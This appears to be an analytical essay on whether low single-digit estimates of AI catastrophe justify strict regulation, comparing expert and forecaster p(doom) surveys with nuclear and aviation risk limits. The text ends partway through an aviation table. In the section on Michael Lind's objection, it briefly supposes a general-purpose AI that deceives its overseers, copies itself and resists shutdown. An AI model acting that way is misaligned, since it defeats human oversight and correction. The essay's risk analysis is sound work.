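# Whether low single-digit estimates of AI catastrophe warrant strict regulation

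## The argument and the estimates it rests on

An AI catastrophe is a disaster in which artificial intelligence kills a large share of humanity. Researchers often set the threshold at 10% of all people alive. Extinction, the death of all or nearly all humans, is a narrower event. Many people who doubt that either will happen still put the chance above zero, often at 1% to 5%. Governments seem to tolerate far less risk than that from nuclear plants, airliners, dams and medicines. Some people therefore argue that under ordinary regulatory practice, AI should already be strictly controlled, and that one can agree without expecting a disaster.

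The comparison reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI developer Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation in a post on X and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views. On September 8 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control.

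Axios also compared AI with other industries. Almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Its example was Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison hardly needs defending at 10%, so the more useful test is whether it still holds at 1%.

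Several prominent people give much higher estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% with no time span, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, reportedly at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites an even wider range, from effectively zero for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

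Insiders call all such guesses p(doom), but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that "doom" means literal extinction to some of them and the collapse of civilization to others, and that no scientific method exists for working out the odds. Some readers also took Hubinger's post for fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. The argument from other industries is meant to work even for a sceptic who rejects all these figures, provided the sceptic grants a 1% chance of catastrophe.

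### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion. Each attracts its own objections.

1. *The chance of an AI catastrophe is at least 1%.* Critics reply that nobody can forecast an unprecedented event decades ahead, so the number is too soft to regulate on.
2. *Regulators of other hazards forbid or tightly control far smaller risks.* The objection here concerns units. A 1% chance over a century is a different quantity from a yearly limit on a single reactor, and medicines regulators work without a general numerical limit and accept serious side effects where the benefit is large enough.
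3. *AI does not differ from those hazards in any way that matters.* Opponents point to differences they think do matter: AI is a general technology with very large benefits, foreign rivals are building it too, and engineers cannot estimate its failures from a record of past ones.
4. *So governments should control AI strictly, even if disaster is unlikely.* Some who accept a good part of the premises still resist this step, because strict rules cost something, because existing law may be enough, or because "strict" could mean anything from a reporting duty to a ban.

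Premise 1 requires only that the chance of catastrophe be at least some minimum. If the true chance is 20%, the argument gets stronger, so objections that the estimates are uncertain weaken it only if they give some reason to think the estimates are too high. The argument is less robust in its step from the premises to the conclusion, which depends on an unstated assumption that strict control would lower the risk.

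The main reason to doubt that assumption is competition. The journalist Herb Scribner wrote in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) that slowing American companies risks handing China an advantage, and that a company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors. Everyone gains if everyone slows down. A safety rule for American reactors protects the people who live near them whatever other countries do, but a rule for American AI developers might change only who builds the dangerous system. This difference is a stronger argument against national rules than against international ones.

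The writer Michael Lind raised a different objection in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026), arguing that there is no "one" AI to regulate. He sees AI as a tool with particular uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security, and thinks existing laws, with modifications, can handle each. He noted that President Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, had both said something similar the same month. Lind's point seems right for a diagnostic program or a trading system. It applies less well to the scenario that frightens Hubinger, in which a single general-purpose system deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists shutdown. That danger would come from frontier AI itself, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whatever sector their customers work in.

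### Where one to five percent comes from

The most quoted figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In autumn 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. Each respondent received one of three questions, chosen at random, about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all of them also answered a broader question: assuming that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, how likely is the long-run result to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"?

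| Event | Time span | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | None given | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None given | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extremely bad outcome, given machines that outperform people at every task | Long run | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

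The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The mean is the ordinary average, and here it is two or three times higher because a minority of very high answers pulls it up. A campaigner can therefore truthfully quote either 5% or 16% from the same question. The respondents also disagree widely. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the psychologist Julian Kauk returned to the data for the first question and reported that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

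Two details matter for the comparison with reactors and aircraft. First, the phrase about disempowerment means that a future in which machines run everything for good and nobody dies would count, so the 5% is not strictly an estimate of deaths. Second, the group that received the narrower question, about losing control of AI, gave the higher median, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could end in extinction and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, and some of the gap may be chance, but it still suggests that the respondents were not relying on any settled calculation.

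Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took the "AI-doomer" perspective for granted. If many sceptics declined for the same reason, the remaining answers would overstate researchers' concern. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods responds that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The strongest evidence against such a bias is that respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so committed worriers did not produce the headline figure. Dietterich also complained that asking for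 the probability of extinction makes extinction seem like a live possibility. That objection is harder to answer with data of this kind, and AI Impacts itself treats the figures as rough estimates with little claim to high reliability.

Lower figures come from a very different exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or disease, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 until then, the institute also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

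Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports catastrophe and extinction separately. Catastrophe was defined as AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a world population below 5,000. The median probability of catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13% among 88 superforecasters and 12% among 30 AI experts. For extinction by 2100, the medians were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among 29 experts.

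The 1% floor holds for catastrophe even among superforecasters, the most sceptical large group, but their estimate for extinction alone is below 1% by a factor of between two and three. A defender of the argument who talks about "everyone dying" while relying on the superforecasters' catastrophe estimate is citing the wrong estimate. In a follow-up survey, 78 of the superforecasters gave a median estimate of 1% for extinction by 2100 if AI able to substitute fully for human labour exists by 2070, compared with 0.225% without that assumption.

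The tournament's larger totals cover every cause of catastrophe, including nuclear war and pandemics, though people sometimes quote them as if they were about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives these totals as a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 for the median expert and 9% for the median superforecaster. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups had not materially changed each other's views after four months of argument. The superforecasters' good record covers mostly short-range questions.

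Newer estimates come from the institute's standing panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, recruited 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere to make monthly forecasts. In the ninth round, between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panel considered a catastrophe in which AI kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The questions described two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for each scenario, which appear below beside the tournament's medians.

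| Group and event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022: AI catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022: extinction from AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022: extinction from AI | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026: AI catastrophe if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
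| Expert panel, 2026: AI catastrophe if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel's forecasts are conditional on how fast AI progresses, so turning them into one overall number requires a view on that speed. Axios describes "breathtaking leaps" over the past year in autonomy, cyber capability and AI's ability to speed up AI research, which fit badly with the slow scenario of AIs as mere assistants. If that scenario is out of date, the panel's forecasts imply a risk above 2% for this century, perhaps well above it. Some panel members gave lower numbers because they expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Their estimates partly assume the policy that the argument is trying to justify, so citing them against regulation would be circular.

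These forecasters considered smaller disasters likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, to an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

Other recent estimates vary widely depending on who is asked. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a mean of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 as of March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points, according to the updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference from that survey largely to who chose to attend, and also to changes in the wording and the two years between them. Kauk asked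 241 AI models the AI Impacts question in November 2026 and got a median of 10% and a mean of 10.2%, with far less disagreement than among humans. He thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including published polls. If so, treating their answers as new evidence would count those polls twice.

How the question is asked can affect estimates even more than who answers it. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by the tournament's researchers in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question's format. Those who first saw example odds for rare events gave much lower estimates. AI researchers are probably less easily swayed, but nobody has shown by how much.

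A range of 1% to 5% fairly describes the low end of the evidence on the probability of catastrophe this century. It is close to the estimates from the superforecasters and the slow-progress panel, and below the AI experts' 2022 estimates.

### How regulators measure and judge a risk

Comparing such a figure with the rules for a dam or a reactor requires a few concepts from safety regulation. Individual risk is one person's yearly chance of dying from a given hazard. Societal risk is the yearly chance that a single event kills many people.

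Hazards that pose the same risk to each individual can pose different risks to society as a whole. Suppose a town of 10,000 people faces two hazards. One kills a single resident every year, and the other has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone. Both give each resident a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, and both cause the same expected number of deaths. Yet most people regard the second as worse because it leaves nobody to rebuild, and regulators who look only at individual risk would miss this difference. An AI catastrophe resembles the second hazard, with the world in place of the town.

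To handle societal risk, regulators in some fields use an F–N curve. This is a line on a chart whose horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and whose vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. The line marks the highest frequency that the regulator will tolerate, and it slopes downward because bigger disasters have to be rarer. A simple version follows the formula

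F = C / Nᵃ

where C sets how strict the line is overall and the exponent a sets how fast tolerance falls as the death toll grows. Suppose a regulator tolerates an accident that kills 10 or more people once in 1,000 years. With a = 1, an accident that kills 100 or more may happen once in 10,000 years: ten times the deaths, a tenth of the frequency. With a = 2 the same accident may happen only once in 100,000 years, which builds in an extra aversion to large disasters. Over a range from 10 deaths to 100 the choice of exponent changes the answer tenfold. Stretch the line to 800 million deaths, about a tenth of humanity, and it changes the answer by a factor of tens of millions. Regulators drew these curves for accidents at industrial sites and dams, and had nothing of that size in mind.

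For risks below a limit, British safety law uses a standard called ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. For example, a plant operator might be considering a new valve that would prevent an expected 0.1 deaths over the plant's lifetime. Governments price such benefits using the value of a statistical life, the sum they assign to preventing one expected death. If that sum is $10 million, the valve is worth $1 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it at a price of $2 million. Under ALARP the operator would probably have to buy it at that price, but could refuse if it cost $50 million.

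ALARP usually applies to risks between two boundaries. A risk above the upper boundary is intolerable, and the operator must reduce it or stop, almost regardless of cost. Regulators seldom press for further reductions once a risk is small enough to fall below the lower one. Many risk frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an article on an expert study of AI risks from late 2025. Defenders of the argument believe that a 1% chance over several decades is also intolerable.

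These tools reflect three ways of deciding, and the strength of the argument depends on which one a regulator uses. The first is to set a fixed limit and refuse anything that exceeds it. A 1% chance of catastrophe looks far too high by this test, once someone converts it into the same units as the limit. The computer scientist Stuart Russell is among those who have proposed a numerical limit for AI. The second is to weigh costs against benefits. A 1% risk cannot decide the matter alone under this approach, because the answer also depends on what AI is worth and how much of the risk a given rule would remove. The third, ALARP, combines the two by setting an upper limit on risk and, below that limit, weighing costs against benefits with a tilt toward reducing risk.

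The third way is precaution, where the regulator withholds permission until the developer has shown that the product is safe enough. The exact probability matters least here, since the developer carries the burden of proof. Survey answers that run from 0% to 70% would be a problem for a cost-benefit analyst, who needs a probability to multiply by the harm, but a precautionary regulator would conclude from them that the developer has not yet shown that the product is safe enough.

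## How nuclear power is held to annual risk limits

Nuclear power is the most commonly cited example, and regulators have set figures for the annual risk of reactor accidents for about four decades. These figures complicate the argument because some limit the risk to a single person living near a plant, others limit the risk of damage to a single reactor, and the best-known American ones are goals with no direct legal force.

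### The American safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American civilian reactors. The 1954 law that governs it requires "adequate protection" of the public without defining the phrase. For two decades regulators required plants to withstand a set of imagined accidents, about which they made pessimistic assumptions. Nobody could calculate the overall chance of a disaster until 1975, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in August 2025. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission told the NRC to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be.

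A 1986 policy statement set two numerical objectives for nuclear plants. For the average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. Later industry guidance expresses these as yearly limits of 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer, which imply existing yearly risks of about 1 in 2,000 for accidental death and 1 in 500 for fatal cancer.

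Both objectives concern individual risk, so a plant beside a city and an identical one beside a village could pass equally well. In 1980, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's independent panel of experts, had proposed limits on total deaths that gave slightly more weight to accidents that kill many people at once. The Commission kept only a qualitative goal for societal risk, which should be "comparable to or less than" the risk from other practical ways of generating electricity.

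Checking a plant against the health objectives is laborious, because an analyst has to work out where the wind would carry the radioactive material and how fast people would leave. The NRC therefore wanted simpler targets for the plant itself. In 1990 it endorsed a benchmark of less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) for core damage, in which the fuel overheats and starts to break down or melt. For a second target, the NRC had suggested in its 1986 statement that a "large release" of radioactive material should be rarer than 1 in a million per reactor-year. Its staff spent years trying to define "large", but abandoned the effort in 1993 after concluding that any definition would make the target several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives.

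In 1997 the staff settled on a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year for large early releases, which escape before nearby residents have evacuated and could kill some of them promptly. This frequency meets the prompt-death objective if the average neighbour's chance of dying in such a release is below 5%, since 5% of 1 in 100,000 is 1 in 2 million.

None of these numbers is a legal limit. The Commission decided in 1990 that the uncertainties were too large to make them licensing requirements, and an NRC staff paper describes the policy statement as "not a regulation", although it influenced later rules. If a plant's estimated core damage frequency is above 1 in 10,000 a year, the NRC does not automatically close the plant, but it expects any changes the owner proposes to the licensing basis to reduce the risk or leave it unchanged. When reactor vendors adopted a goal ten times stricter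 for new designs, the Commission applauded them but declined to make it compulsory. The premise that regulators "forbid" far smaller risks therefore overstates the force of the American targets.

### The British and Dutch limits

Britain comes closer to a fixed limit. In *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988, revised in 1992), the Health and Safety Executive, then the country's nuclear safety regulator, treated a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for any member of the public and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the risk must be kept as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The present regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, uses the same two figures to judge the risk that accidents pose to people outside a site. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, whether at once or years later, its upper target is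 1 in 100,000 a year and its lower target is 1 in 10 million.

Dutch nuclear law goes further and makes a societal limit a condition of the licence. An accident that directly kills 10 or more people outside the plant must have a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000. For larger death tolls the limit follows the steeper kind of F–N curve, with an exponent of 2:

F = 0.001 / N²

The limit for an accident that directly kills 100 people is once in 10 million years, and for one that directly kills 1,000 it is once in a billion years.

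| Measure | Who or what it covers | Yearly figure | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US prompt-death objective | Average person within a mile | 1 in 2 million | Policy goal |
| US cancer objective | People within 10 miles | 1 in 500,000 | Policy goal |
| US core damage | One reactor | 1 in 10,000 | Working benchmark |
| US large early release | One reactor | 1 in 100,000 | Working benchmark |
| British upper level | Any member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Intolerable above it |
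| British lower level | Any member of the public | 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable below it |
| Dutch societal limit, 10 or more direct deaths | One plant | 1 in 100,000 | Licence condition |
| Dutch societal limit, 100 or more direct deaths | One plant | 1 in 10 million | Licence condition |

The table gives a figure of 1 in 10,000 for both the United States and Britain, but the American figure is the annual chance that a reactor's core is severely damaged, which may hurt nobody, while the British figure is the annual chance that a particular person dies. The three countries also treat large accidents differently. For an accident that kills 100 people, the Dutch limit is a hundred times stricter than the British upper target, even though the British figure includes deaths from cancers that appear decades later and the Dutch one does not. Anyone who wants to hold another technology to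 "the nuclear standard" has to choose among these standards.

### How engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown

Reactor cores fail too rarely for engineers to estimate the odds from past core failures. Instead, they use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the chances of the smaller failures that would have to happen first. Plants have long records of these smaller failures, such as pumps that did not start, valves that stuck and power lines that went down. The method is easiest to follow using a simplified plant with invented numbers.

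The analyst first lists events that could start an accident. One is losing the connection to the electricity grid, which in this example happens once every 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. This could start an accident because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and the pumps that remove the heat need power.

The plant has two diesel generators for this purpose, and the analyst draws a fault tree for them. At the top of the tree is the failure of interest, "no backup power", and below it are the ways it could come about. Each generator fails to run on 2% of the occasions when the plant needs it. Both have to fail, so an "and" gate joins them and the analyst multiplies:

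0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

That multiplication assumes that the two failures have nothing to do with each other. A flood or a bad delivery of fuel could disable both generators together. Say the chance of such a common-cause failure is 0.001. Either route leaves the plant without power, so an "or" gate joins them, and with numbers this small the analyst can simply add:

0.0004 + 0.001 = 0.0014

An event tree then follows the accident forward in time. Suppose that batteries and a steam-driven pump keep the core cool until power returns in nine cases out of ten. In the tenth case the core overheats. The yearly frequency of core damage by this route is

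0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.1 = 0.000007

or 7 in a million, which uses up 7% of the 1 in 10,000 benchmark. The analyst repeats the exercise for broken pipes, fires, earthquakes and hundreds of other sequences, and adds up the results. The advisory committee supported a rule of thumb in 1985 that no single issue should account for more than about 10% of any target.

Two further stages cover what happens outside the reactor. The first estimates whether the containment, the heavy structure around the reactor, will hold after the core has failed. If the containment fails early one time in ten, this sequence produces a large early release 0.7 times in a million years. The second calculates where the radioactive material goes and how many people it harms. The NRC applied all of these stages to five American plants in a study first released in draft in 1987.

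The example also shows the method's main weakness. The shared failure contributes more than twice as much risk as the two independent ones, but the analyst has the least data on it. An analyst who never thought of the flood would have reported 2 in a million instead of 7. In March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid. The tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

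Calculated risks can also differ widely between nearly identical plants. In a 2000 report, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of the industry, compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same owner and the same Westinghouse design. In the first calculations, an accident at Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely than one at Sequoyah, and later calculations cut the ratio to two. The advisory committee had warned in 1987 of "a fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk", but it still thought the staff would make more consistent decisions with the method than without it. That seems a fair judgment, because even when a fault tree is badly wrong, another engineer can find the faulty branch and test it, which nobody can do with a survey answer about AI.

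### What surrounds the numbers

An applicant for an American reactor licence has to show that the plant meets many engineering rules on design, construction, testing and operation. A good risk estimate is not enough to get the licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission presumes that a plant that complies with the rules provides adequate protection, and it can demand more if it learns of a new danger.

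The rules are based on defence in depth, the practice of placing several barriers between the fuel and the public so that no single failure is enough to cause a release. Metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel holds the tubes, and a containment surrounds the vessel. Regulators also prefer sites away from large populations and require emergency plans. The practice is older than the safety goals and partly reflects distrust of calculated risks. In 1980 the advisory committee doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than 1 in 10,000 a year, because sabotage and earthquakes are hard to model. It therefore wanted a separate limit on how often a meltdown leads to a large release. The NRC later approved a target that the containment in new designs should fail in no more than one in ten core damage accidents.

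The NRC stations inspectors permanently at operating plants and can shut a plant down. In March 1987 it closed Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed shut for about two years. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse in Ohio, where they suspected cracks in the top of the reactor vessel, but then agreed to let the plant run until February. Workers who inspected the vessel soon after it shut down found that acid had eaten through the top, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure.

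A nuclear plant must generally make any change needed for adequate protection, the legal minimum, whatever the expense. The NRC may require further improvements at an existing plant only if they bring a "substantial increase" in safety and the benefits justify the cost. Like ALARP, this system sets a floor and weighs costs above it, but it does not favour safety in that weighing as ALARP does. The NRC has also declined to set any goal for contaminated land. After Fukushima its staff offered to explore one, but in 2013 the Commission chose to update its guidance on cost-benefit analysis instead.

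### The targets against experience

The world has about 440 working power reactors. If each exactly met the American benchmark of a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, there would be an average of 440 × 1/10,000 = 0.044 core damage events a year, or about one every 23 years.

Three accidents at commercial plants have destroyed five reactor cores, one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so meeting the benchmark exactly would mean about two such events. The actual rate is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or one lost core per 4,000. Even if every reactor met the benchmark, three or more accidents would happen by chance about a third of the time. Five or more independent core losses would happen only about 5% of the time, but the three at Fukushima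 had a single cause.

This comparison could be off in either direction. It leaves out several smaller accidents that melted part of a core, including those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, and counting them would worsen the record. But the benchmark is American and newer than two of the three accidents, and the NRC would never have licensed a reactor like Chernobyl's. American plants alone have lost one core in about 5,000 reactor-years, compared with an expected 0.5 at the benchmark rate. With so few events, nobody can tell a fleet that meets the benchmark from one that misses it by a factor of two. The record is even less useful for judging new designs, whose estimated risks are at least ten times lower than those of existing plants.

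The record against the release target is worse. At 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, the same fleet would average one large early release every 227 years, and the expected number from all reactor operation to date would be 0.2. Chernobyl counts as one under any definition. Fukushima is arguable, because it contaminated a wide area but its radiation killed nobody promptly.

Experience suggests that the rate of core damage at reactors worldwide has been within a small factor of the 1 in 10,000 benchmark, without clearly meeting it. Core damage is also far less severe than mass death. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island and nobody died, so the benchmark is the wrong figure to compare with an estimate of the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity.

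### Whether nuclear rules became too strict

Citing nuclear practice as a model assumes that it is sensible, but many economists and energy analysts think it has led to more deaths. They argue that strict rules made reactors slow and expensive to build, so utilities burned coal and gas instead, and the air pollution killed far more people than reactor accidents would have.

Markandya and Wilkinson (2007), in *Electricity Generation and Health*, estimated that in Europe coal caused about 25 deaths from air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, gas about 3, and nuclear power fewer than 0.1. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing it with coal would kill about 200 more people a year through air pollution. A reactor with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of core damage would cause as many deaths on average only if each such accident killed 2 million people. The World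 Health Organization estimates that up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to radiation from Chernobyl could eventually die from it.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that fossil fuels replaced most of the nuclear power Germany lost by closing reactors, and that the added pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. However, voters and politicians chose the phase-out, so the estimate measures the harm from closing reactors rather than from strict safety rules.

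The evidence that safety rules drove up the cost of nuclear power is mixed. American reactors did become expensive. The two newest, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, and started about seven years late. The White House's 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, notes that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, and only a fraction as many since. But *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) traced over half of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987 to "soft" items such as supervising labour. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that. Some of the supervision probably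 existed to satisfy inspectors, so the soft costs are not entirely separate from regulation. Slower growth in electricity demand and cheap gas also hurt the industry.

Defenders of the rules also reply that nuclear power's death rate is low partly because of regulation, so the low rate does not show that regulation was unnecessary. Death counts leave out much of the damage, too. Fukushima forced well over 100,000 people from their homes, and the evacuation itself killed many elderly residents. And if coal is so much deadlier, governments could have regulated it more tightly.

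The critics' case seems strongest where coal was the alternative to nuclear power, as it was for most of the period when American reactor orders collapsed. It is weaker where the alternative is gas, wind or solar power. In 1980 the advisory committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant generating 10 terawatt-hours would cause 10 to 200 deaths, and proposed that a nuclear plant with the same output should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths. By that reasoning, a regulator who delays a reactor should also count the deaths from coal.

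### The American reforms of 2025 and 2026

President Trump sided with the critics in Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025. The order gave the NRC 18 months to revise its regulations, with a focus on "balancing safety concerns with the benefits of nuclear energy", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). It also set an 18-month deadline for decisions on licences to build and run new reactors. By March 2026 the NRC had published or scheduled 21 proposed rules and expected to meet its November 23 deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026).

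Many of the changes speed up procedure. In April the NRC loosened the rules for the hearings it must hold on some licences. In October it finalised separate rules for hearings in which opponents contest a licence, aiming to resolve most cases in about a year and the simplest in six months. Another October rule lets companies support an application with data from reactors that the Energy Department or the War Department has already tested. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes this rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences between the tested and commercial reactors that could affect safety.

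Part 53, a new optional route for licensing advanced reactors, gives calculated risk a larger role. The Commissioners approved it on March 26, 2026, after nearly six years of work that began with a 2019 law. Probabilistic risk assessments mostly supplement the engineering requirements under the older rules. Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* explains that they are central to classifying safety equipment and planning for emergencies under Part 53, and that applicants propose their own risk measures and targets. Part 53 therefore puts more weight on the kind of estimates that diverged at Sequoyah and Watts Bar.

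The most disputed proposal would end a rule that American operators have followed for 50 years. They must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when doses are already below the legal maximum. The rule is related to the British ALARP standard. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop it and leave the maximum doses unchanged. Operators would instead take set precautions that become stricter as doses approach the limit. "We're just removing the ambiguity," the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters, according to McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warned that people near nuclear sites could receive higher doses, with unclear effects on their health.

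ALARA is based on the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold, so any reduction does some good. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the NRC considered replacing this approach with fixed dose limits alone, but kept the model as the best consensus available. This makes the proposal's scientific basis awkward, because the NRC now also argues that the model can make operators too cautious at low doses and that the existing limits protect the public well enough. In the terms of British safety law, the proposal keeps the upper boundary but weakens the duty to keep reducing risk below it.

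In November the NRC changed the role of the advisory committee that had drafted the first safety goals. A new rule focuses the committee's reviews on the issues that matter most for safety, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies, so that licensing can meet the order's deadlines. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, in support of the change.

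## How aviation reached one in a billion per flight hour

An Australian survey has used flying, a familiar standard of safety, as the yardstick for how safe people want AI to be. The best-known figure in aviation is a limit of 1 in a billion per flight hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives it as an example of a risk threshold, a stated limit on how likely a harm may be. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, the limit works out to about 1 in 330,000 a year, which is roughly 30 times stricter than the American benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for reactor core damage. The unconverted figures differ by a factor of 100,000, but most of that gap arises because one is per hour and the other per year. The aviation limit also applies to a single type of failure, and an aircraft can fail in many ways.

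### The worse the failure, the rarer it must be

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the designs of American aircraft. Its main rule on the systems of large aircraft, section 25.1309 of the aviation regulations, states most of its limits in words rather than numbers. The current version, in FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable", meaning that it is not expected to happen during the entire operating life of all aircraft of a given type. The matching numbers come from an advisory circular, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which has no legal force.

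A manufacturer first lists what the aircraft's systems do, such as steering, braking or showing the altitude. Engineers then work out what would happen if each function stopped or malfunctioned. The severity of the effect determines how rare the failure has to be.

| Severity | Typical effect | Required rarity | Highest average chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
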